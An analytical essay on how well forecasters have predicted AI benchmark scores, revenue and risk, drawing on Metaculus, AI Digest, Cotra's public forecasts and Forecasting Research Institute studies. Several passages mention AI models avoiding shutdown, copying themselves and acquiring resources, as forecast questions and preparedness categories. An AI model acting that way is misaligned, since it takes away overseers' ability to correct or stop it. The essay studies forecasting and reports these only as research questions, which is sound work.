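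He got more out of the two questions by checking his reasoning as well as his numbers. In 2022 he had listed ways in which systems might improve on MATH, estimated how much each could add, and decided that 14 points in total was easy to imagine. Afterwards he put the actual gain at 18 points (the two published records are 19 apart) and divided it up roughly as follows:

- 8 points from training the model on its own correct solutions, written out step by step
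- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and its training data
- 2 points from more training data
- a loss of 1 point from less training on mathematical text

Steinhardt foresaw most of these, but he forgot that newer models usually train on more data and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some ways. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models, but he also expected better prompting to help, and it played no part in the record. The breakdown for MATH is partly guesswork because OpenAI published little about GPT-4. Still, a written explanation gives a forecaster several things to check for each question, which partly makes up for having so few questions.

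### Sixty-nine resolved questions

Open Philanthropy's tournament offers a larger sample, with 69 of its 111 questions resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto scored the Metaculus community's last forecast on each of the 69 using a logarithmic scale. As with the Baseline score, an even spread of probability earns 0. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the numeric questions that had resolved on Metaculus. About three in ten forecasts did worse than an even spread.

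The tournament's forecasts were unbiased overall only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. A forecaster who saw only the overall result would have seen no bias to correct. To benefit from the scoring, they would have needed separate results for each type of question, but some types had few questions.

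Prieto found no relationship between accuracy and the time from a question's close to its resolution, even after accounting for the type of question. But he was mostly comparing questions that resolved within a year with ones that took about two years, which may be too short a span for accuracy to decline. In Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Prieto's comparison also cannot show whether people improve with practice, because he did not follow the same forecasters from one round to the next.

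The prize money did not raise the community's performance to its usual level either. Prieto suggests that the questions were harder than most on the site, or forecasters put less effort into them. He found no benefit from larger crowds, but each question already had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding more at that size probably helps little.

In Metaculus' earlier series for top forecasters and AI safety experts, he found that participants averaged 1.766 on the 11 numeric questions, with no sign of bias. The open tournament a year later did much worse, even though by then there was more experience with AI questions on the site and the tournament offered prize money. Of his findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that practice helps. Eleven questions on different topics can't prove much, but who was forecasting seems to have mattered more than how long Metaculus had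 been asking about AI.

### One person's yearly cycle

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, is a useful example of what annual scoring does for a single forecaster. She has published her forecasts and her reactions to the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Cotra answered the survey on 13 December 2024 and reviewed her answers in January 2026. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's score jumped about a week after she answered. She had underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting about $17 billion, while the organisers put it at $30.5 billion. Many people believe that forecasters do the reverse, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating AI's practical use. Cotra felt that she had done so in earlier years, but couldn't be sure because she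 hadn't written those forecasts down.

Cotra found it harder to explain the error in her revenue forecast than to spot it. At first she thought she had misread the question, but then she realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion by the growth she expected. A friend had put the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by the same growth would have given about $24 billion, so much of her miss may have come from the survey's figure rather than her judgement. She forecast $110 billion for the end of 2026 and described this as roughly a fivefold increase, although it is about 3.6 times $30.5 billion.

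Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon needed revising within weeks. She forecast the longest time horizon of any model at a 50% success rate, an easier standard than the 80% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The record in January was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra chose 24 hours because recent progress had been faster. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

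Feedback came very quickly, but it was imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At the low end of that range, the model would barely have beaten the old record. Cotra therefore considered evidence besides the overall estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and AI agents elsewhere had completed well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

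In January she had also forecast ten less measurable tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She scored these forecasts early, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By 13 August, AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks. One system had played a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and several had solved every problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra thought AI could probably also produce a simple visual novel, a story-based game, from a one-paragraph prompt. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and AI was close to making a coherent four-minute video.

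One of the harder tasks was to write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but readers doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra decided that AI had beaten her forecast "in spirit". AI had not organised a 100-guest wedding or matched a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*.

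Overall, she concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That conclusion depends on how early the successes came, especially in mathematics, because the number of successes alone doesn't establish it. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. By mid-August it had completed roughly three and one, so the year-end totals could still match her forecast almost exactly.

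She also learned from the exercise that she had set the two thresholds for her video tasks too close together. The harder task was a festival-quality film of more than ten minutes, but much of the difficulty might already lie in making four coherent minutes. She had also chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

### Other reasons for better forecasts

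In 2025, several well-informed forecasters overestimated AI progress, which the crowds of 2022 had underestimated. Cotra was too optimistic about most benchmarks. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project found that progress on that benchmark had been surprisingly slow and that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. These forecasters may have overcorrected for the earlier misses, or they may always have expected faster progress than other people did.

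When a survey's forecasts are accurate, it's also hard to tell whether the forecasters learned from past mistakes or the survey attracted people who already had the right expectations. AI Digest recruited the 2025 forecasters mainly through its own newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median benchmark forecasts were nearly right, but a group that expects rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress even if its members have learned nothing from earlier forecasts.

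Steinhardt saw a similar problem in his own comparison of experts. In 2022 he thought AI researchers were even worse than the crowd at predicting benchmarks, but in 2023 he found that the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had done better than the superforecasters. He suspected that experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right. The tournament's experts had also put more work into their answers. In 2022 he had been thinking of hallway remarks, whereas the tournament asked for exact probabilities and offered small rewards for accuracy.

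Forecasters also have better data now. When they first forecast MATH scores in 2021, there were published results for only a couple of language models. A reader of *AI forecasting one year in* suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, a language test on which the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. In 2023, Sempere was still asking for somebody to collect such trends systematically. By January 2026, Cotra could consult METR's series, which goes back to 2019, and Epoch AI's index, which stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She forecast that the index would reach 169 by the end of 2026, almost exactly what adding one year's rise would give. Simple extrapolation had already matched the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so a fair test of whether people are improving would be whether they beat the trend line by more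 each year.

The questions can also become easier. When the MATH record was 7%, a forecaster could be wrong by up to 93 points. Once the MMLU record reached 86.4%, a forecaster who expected further progress could be at most 13.6 points too low. Average errors in percentage points will shrink as scores approach 100%, even if forecasters don't improve.

Even when individual forecasters learn, platforms may lose that knowledge when they leave. Sempere describes steady turnover among forecasters, most of whom are hobbyists and forecast less as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable. Projects often end when the person running them moves on. A platform that has asked AI questions for eight years may therefore still rely on people who are new to them.

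None of these exercises had a control group. To measure the effect of feedback, organisers would need to give the same people similar questions for several years, send prompt scores to a random half of them, and compare both halves with a trend line. A surprising new model would then affect both halves. Organisers would still need many rounds, including some with slow progress, because a group that had merely become more optimistic would score better whenever progress was fast. LEAP would suit this experiment because it surveys the same panel every month.

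## What do correct benchmark forecasts tell us about AGI and AI's effects?

Most people who ask for a forecast of a mathematics score care about something larger, such as when AGI will arrive, what it will do to the economy or whether it will be dangerous. A correct forecast can fail to help them for three reasons. The test may measure a narrow skill, so a system can score well without being able to do the wider job. The skill may be real but not produce the effect people care about, perhaps because companies are slow to use it. And people who are good at forecasting next year's scores may be no better than anyone else at forecasting events decades away.

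Sempere gives an example of how AI's effects may not match its skill at existing tasks. Someone who wants to automate a restaurant will probably design a menu and a style of service that suit machines, rather than build machines that do exactly what waiters and cooks do now. Similarly, portable music players gave people a different experience from a concert without automating the concert hall. A test of whether AI can do today's tasks could therefore make its effects look either too small or too large.

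Forecasting researchers knew about the problem before most of these results came in. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock described good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Karger and Tetlock then worked on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which opened three months later.

### A measure of relevance

One way to measure a short-term question's relevance is to calculate how much its answer would change a long-term probability on average. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030 and a 90% chance that some model will pass a certain test score this year. The forecaster will raise the AGI estimate to 21% if a model passes and cut it to 11% if none does. The average change is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 9) = 1.8 percentage points.

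Suppose the forecaster thinks another question is equally likely to resolve yes or no, and that the answer would move the AGI estimate to either 30% or 10%. The average move is 10 points, more than five times as large as for the previous question.

Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, as it does here: (0.9 × 21) + (0.1 × 11) = 20. If it doesn't, the forecaster already expects to revise it in a known direction and should do so now. If q is the probability of a yes, the average size of the revision is 2q(1 − q) times the gap between the two later estimates. The factor 2q(1 − q) is 0.5 for an even-odds question but only 0.18 for one that is 90% likely to resolve yes. A question can therefore be uninformative because its answer is already almost certain, or because both answers would lead to similar estimates.

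Forecasters get their best scores on questions they can answer confidently, but a result they confidently expected changes their other beliefs very little. In the first example, the forecaster will probably be right, and being right will change their AGI estimate by one point.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure called "value of information". It replaces the move in percentage points with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and averages this over the possible answers to the near-term question. It then divides the average by the maximum, which is the value of learning the long-term answer itself. On this scale, the first AGI example scores 0.6% and the second 6.5%.

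The logarithms in this formula matter when the long-term probability is small. A forecaster who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled their estimate of the risk, though it rose by only 0.1 percentage points. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues consider such a change often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

Both measures describe what a particular person expects to learn. That person may be wrong about how the two events are connected, and someone with a different view of AI may get a very different value for the same question.

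### How forecasters did in 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 is a useful test because the same people forecast benchmark scores and some of AI's wider effects. Epoch AI counts 421 forecasters, while the leaderboard lists 413. Most were fairly new to the field. Although 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of those had five years or less. They were also unusually worried, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

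The forecasters gave these medians for the end of 2025:

| Question | Figure when forecasting opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
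| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one large miss on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Based on the forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at attacking real systems.

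The forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 7 points. Many pointed out that companies were working specifically to raise this score, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they rise above the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were right and finds it slightly puzzling that the result wasn't closer to 90%. It doubts that faulty tasks explain the shortfall.

The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The median was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

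Revenue was harder to forecast, and the median forecaster expected a little over half of the three companies' actual total. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

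Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, roughly matching the 80% target. For revenue, only 58% did.

Part of the contrast comes from how each quantity is measured. A score cannot go above 100%, but revenue has no such limit. On Cybench, the worst benchmark forecast, the median forecaster predicted 27 of the 47 points gained, or 57%. On revenue they predicted $11.3 billion of the $25.7 billion gained, or 44%. By this measure, the Cybench forecast was nearly as bad as the revenue forecast. The forecast of public concern was more than three times the result but only 1.4 percentage points away from it.

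Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its preparedness ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, and 65% for "model autonomy", which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. Both ratings rose. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it rose too. The question about a fourth category, persuasion, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

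The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about forecasting skill. On the question they missed, many forecasters argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees that they hadn't. But OpenAI's rule also allowed a high rating if a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard. These forecasters had focused on the most advanced form of the skill and overlooked the danger of making a more ordinary skill available to more people.

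The median forecaster predicted test scores roughly correctly but underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Because these errors were in opposite directions, it is hard to find one rule for predicting effects from scores. Assuming that AI always matters more than benchmarks suggest would have improved the revenue forecast but worsened the forecast of public concern.

Epoch AI's simpler explanation for some of the difference is that forecasters had better data on benchmarks. They could look up a series of scores and extend it, but had much less data on revenue or opinion polls. If that is the main reason, forecasts of AI's effects should improve as people collect more data, even if the connection between scores and effects remains weak.

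### Does being right about scores mean that AGI is near?

The organisers chose these five tests for their relevance to AI research. Many people who expect AGI soon think that AI systems will first learn to do AI research, and will then speed up the development of everything else. If so, a test of research skills could be a better guide to the future than a test of, say, medical knowledge, because improvements in those skills would cause further progress. RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench all involve a lot of coding, which AI researchers need. Epoch AI considers the link to AI research more debatable for OSWorld and FrontierMath, though using a computer and reasoning about technical problems are probably important in research too.

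RE-Bench is the most direct of the five, and its result shows how a relevant test can still be too narrow. METR built it from seven open-ended problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2, an old language model, or making code run faster on a graphics chip. Each problem comes with working code. A system scores 0 for matching that code's performance and 1 for matching a reference result by human experts, and METR averages the scores. The record at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which is above the human reference.

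Epoch AI does not conclude that AI could do a researcher's job. The tasks are "clean", meaning that the system gets quick feedback on how well it is doing and rarely has to handle several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many parallel projects. The final record also came from a run on only five of the seven problems. Someone who had known the score a year in advance would have known that AI could beat the reference on well-defined problems. That is valuable, but they still wouldn't have known whether AI could decide which problems to work on.

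The AI Futures Project tentatively drew a more direct conclusion from the survey. The forecasters' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, and their forecasts of benchmark scores were about right, which it said would "naively" indicate that AI is roughly on track to reach human level by then.

The inference has some force. If scores had stalled in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 would have had good reason to move their dates back. Instead, scores came in roughly where they expected. But as with the question that was 90% likely to resolve yes, the expected result should only slightly raise the probability they give to human-level AI by 2030, by much less than a stall would have lowered it.

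A correct benchmark forecast is also better evidence for a view about AGI when people with other views forecast something different. On the benchmark questions, forecasters with AGI dates of 2030 or earlier had an average score of −0.014, where higher is better, and those with later dates had +0.059. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39). The group with earlier dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but not by enough for one year's results to show which group was right.

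Under Bayes' rule, benchmark scores can leave the probability of AGI by a given date almost unchanged. A 20% chance of AGI by 2030 is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the observed scores were 1.1 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2030 as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise to 0.275 and the probability to 21.6%. If the scores were three times as likely, the probability rises to 43%. Nobody has measured this likelihood ratio, but two groups that predicted different AGI dates forecast the scores with similar accuracy, which suggests that the ratio was close to 1.

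Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 when the two compared views. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weak proxy. Someone with that view could predict every score correctly and still expect AGI to take decades, so high scores alone cannot settle the disagreement.

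Erdil's position would be more convincing if it included near-term predictions that could fail. Revenue would be a reasonable thing to predict, because customers pay for work they find useful, regardless of test scores. Its 4.8-fold growth in 2025 is some evidence against the view that models are improving at tests without becoming much more useful. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception.

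But $30.4 billion is tiny compared with the wages of all the workers human-level AI could replace, so revenue could grow very fast for several more years under either view. To separate Erdil's view from Lifland's, a question would need to be one where they predict different answers and agree in advance that the answer is evidence about AGI.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark scores might not show whose longer-term forecasts to trust. The 2022 tournament was set up to examine this. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI.

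Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
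| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so than the superforecasters. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

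People who expect new technology to advance quickly will tend to look accurate in forecasts about AI benchmarks and inaccurate in forecasts about hydrogen. Accuracy on AI benchmarks therefore may not reflect general forecasting skill.

Both groups did better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the group beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

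The no-change rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. It would have failed badly on MATH, where the record rose from about 50% in mid-2022 to nearly 95% by the end of 2024. Sempere's example of the rare catastrophe also shows how a rule can have a good record and still miss a large change.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on the risks of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold consistently different views from the least accurate quarter.

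The researchers found that accurate short-term forecasters disagreed about the long term much as other people did. This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody yet knows the right answers for 2100 and the researchers could compare short-run accuracy only with long-run opinions. But someone who wanted to defer to the best short-term forecasters would still not know whether to be worried. In 2023, Sempere noticed a similar disagreement between his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, which was relatively confident that AI would transform the world, and the forecasters chosen for the tournament, who were more doubtful.

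Luck could also obscure a real correlation. With only 38 questions, many of them related, chance has a large effect on which forecasters score best. If luck accounted for 90% of the variance in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only about 0.13 (0.4 × √0.1), which could easily be indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people.

The results differ slightly for AI alone, where the experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the outcomes that occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues report that AI experts in the tournament were also much more worried than superforecasters about extinction from AI. The experts' better forecasts are at most weak evidence for the worried side, because they come from comparing two groups on four outcomes, all of which depended on progress in language models. People can also expect rapid progress without expecting it to be deadly.

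Some evidence suggests that long-range forecasting is possible. In a 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues, experts forecasting slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. They beat simple historical averages on at least some types of questions, though they were much less accurate than over periods of up to two years. But AI progress is not slow-moving, and it has no 25-year record of comparable forecasts.

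The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' accuracy, but a no would provide little evidence about either group's.

### Would the answers change anyone's mind about risk?

In two other studies, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term questions whose answers would affect people's long-term beliefs. Both studies used the danger from AI, not the date of AGI, as the long-term question. They can show how much a test score would affect someone's fear of catastrophe, but a score that had no effect on that fear might still change their estimate of when AGI will arrive by a lot.

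In the first study, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried participants were experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

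The sceptics and the worried participants barely converged. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%. Some worried participants said they changed their forecasts because of outside events, mainly governments and the public starting to take AI more seriously.

The best question for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. If the answer was yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that would still leave the two sides far apart.

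Logic limits how much any single question could have been expected to narrow the disagreement. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal today's. And if the two sides had agreed that some likely event would settle the matter, they would have disagreed less to begin with.

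Ordinary measures of AI ability would do little to change participants' estimates. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if AI wrote successful academic review articles and popular apps by 2030, or if the American economy grew by an average of 4% a year. Some participants thought 4% growth was not unusual enough to be evidence about AI. One saw it as possible evidence both that AI was safe enough to use widely and that it was becoming more powerful, which would push the estimate in opposite directions.

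A breakthrough in mathematics would not have changed participants' risk estimates much more. They considered whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The worried group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. The median worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved one of these problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

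Each side's most informative question was about the opinions of people it trusted. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk had reached 5% by 2030, and the worried participants from whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of it. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated these opinions as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, since they couldn't say in advance what that evidence would be. That makes a panel's future opinion more informative than any one score, though forecasters would again be predicting other people's judgements.

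The two sides also largely agreed about AI's future abilities. Asked whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. But they disagreed about the consequences. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Higher benchmark scores can't do much to resolve this dispute, because both sides already expect very capable AI.

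McCaslin and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI and risk experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee described events, at successive dates, that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. These events form a "conditional tree", a diagram whose branches show how the estimate changes if each event does or doesn't happen. The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions and had eight sceptical superforecasters judge which were most informative. The same group then judged ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

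Here are some of the results, as percentages of the maximum value of information. Eleven worried experts rated some of the same questions, with four to six of them answering each one:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
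| AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys more than $1 million of goods or services a year on its own by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Question about language models playing chess | 0.00% | not asked |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair, because people on forecasting platforms often choose questions that interest them for their own sake. The popular questions also weren't all about AI's abilities, and the study did not compare benchmark questions as a group with all the others.

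Learning whether AI had matched human intelligence by 2040 would settle only 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, so a benchmark score that matters to them only as evidence about human–machine parity can't settle more. The experts thought parity was about thirty times as informative. For them, a benchmark closely tied to human-level AI could be worth forecasting even if extinction is their only concern.

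Revenue scored higher than the measures of ability that the superforecasters rated, but it was also what forecasters got most wrong in the 2025 survey. If the ratings are right, the survey's forecasters were more accurate on the kind of question that matters less. But the differences between individual questions in the table could easily be due to chance. One person accounted for most of the top question's score among superforecasters. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. Without them, the average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

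The two studies are also not fully independent, because all eight superforecasters in the conditional-trees study had taken part in the earlier collaboration. Much of the evidence that near-term ability questions have little effect on sceptics' views therefore comes from the same few people.

Distant questions were far more informative to the experts in the conditional-trees study. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The near-term average is about the same as the 0.6% in the example where a forecaster's AGI estimate moves by 1.8 points. So the experts could wait as long for an answer that would matter to them as they would for the answer to an AGI-date question.

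A good near-term question can do better for a particular person. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each participant's own best question, and the median score was 5.3% of the maximum for worried participants and 9.5% for sceptics. For a worried participant whose estimate is 25%, a score of 5.3% is like that of a question with a 20% chance of resolving yes, where a yes would lower the estimate to about 6% and a no would raise it to about 30%. The average move would be 7.5 points. But participants chose different questions, so no single question would do this for everybody.

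All these figures depend on people predicting how they would react to an event that hasn't happened, and there are signs that they don't do this very well. The worried group considered a scenario in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes of thought, their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37%. When participants had about an hour, the median fell to 17%, below the group's starting estimate, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. One possible reason for the lower median is that a disaster might frighten governments into acting. Will Aldred, a reader, raised the same point about the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional-trees study, and was surprised that its experts were so sure a warning would be bad news.

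## What happens to a question when models approach the top score?

A benchmark forecast is informative about AI progress only while better systems still score noticeably higher. This ends at saturation, when leading systems score so close to a benchmark's effective maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year.

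### Why scores flatten near the top

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then slow ones again. This can happen even if AI improves at a steady rate. Suppose the best system answers 1% of a test's questions correctly, which is odds of 1 to 99, and every six months of progress multiplies those odds by four. The top score at six-month intervals will be 1%, 4%, 14%, 39%, 72%, 91%, 98% and 99%. The fourth half-year adds 33 points and the last adds less than two, although the underlying improvement is the same.

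A question about this test is therefore most useful if it resolves while scores are in the middle of the curve. Two forecasters who disagree by six months about the pace of progress could give answers 33 points apart there, compared with a point or two near the top.

Chance can easily hide a difference that small. On a test of 500 questions, a system with a true accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about one point (√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.0097), so systems at 95% and 96% might swap places on another 500 questions of the same kind. Ability is also harder to estimate near the top, because an improvement in ability raises the score so little there. On the curve above, with ability measured as the logarithm of the odds, the uncertainty in ability is 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, and five times as large at 99%, even though the standard error of the score itself is larger at 50% (2.2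 points).

### Why the ceiling can be below 100%

Benchmarks contain mistakes. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of questions, a system that solves every problem correctly will score 97%. A system at 95% is then two points from the ceiling instead of five, and halving its real errors would raise its score by only one point. A system that scores 99% must have matched the key's wrong answer on at least two-thirds of the faulty questions, which should make people suspicious.

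Lucky guesses can raise the ceiling slightly. If 4% of the questions on a multiple-choice test have no defensible answer, and a system guesses randomly among four options on those, its maximum expected score is 96% plus a quarter of 4%, or 97%.

Forecasters rarely know how many benchmark questions are faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine benchmarks that found "invalid question rates" from 2% on a mathematics section of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The 42% probably covers only a sample of suspicious questions, because the accompanying chart labels the figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. On that reading, reviewers found 21 faulty questions among those 50, and the highest achievable score on GSM8K could be far above 58%.

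"100%" can also mean different things. Stanford HAI puts performance on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 at close to 100%, whereas AI Digest resolved its survey question at 80.9%. Stanford HAI expresses each year's best result as a percentage of human performance, so 100% on its scale doesn't mean that AI fixed every bug.

### The last forecast on MATH

In August 2021, Steinhardt's Hypermind forecasters expected MATH scores of 21% in mid-2023, 31% in mid-2024 and 52% in mid-2025. A straight line between the last two forecasts gives about 42% for 1 January 2025. Barnett's MATH question resolved on that day at 94.8%, about 53 points higher. Steinhardt had calculated in 2021 that the forecasters' trend was consistent with 80% by about 2028.

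The final Metaculus median of 95.05% missed by a quarter of a point, which is much less impressive than it looks because the question stayed open until the day it resolved. A record can only rise, so every valid score published before then set a minimum for the answer. By the end, only a few points separated that minimum from 100%.

For that last forecast, people still had to guess whether another model would appear in the final days and which published scores the administrators would accept. The community gave a 25% chance to a score below 92.9%, when it should have given none if the winning score was already public and clearly valid. Some forecasters may have been unsure which results would count, or may not have updated their forecasts.

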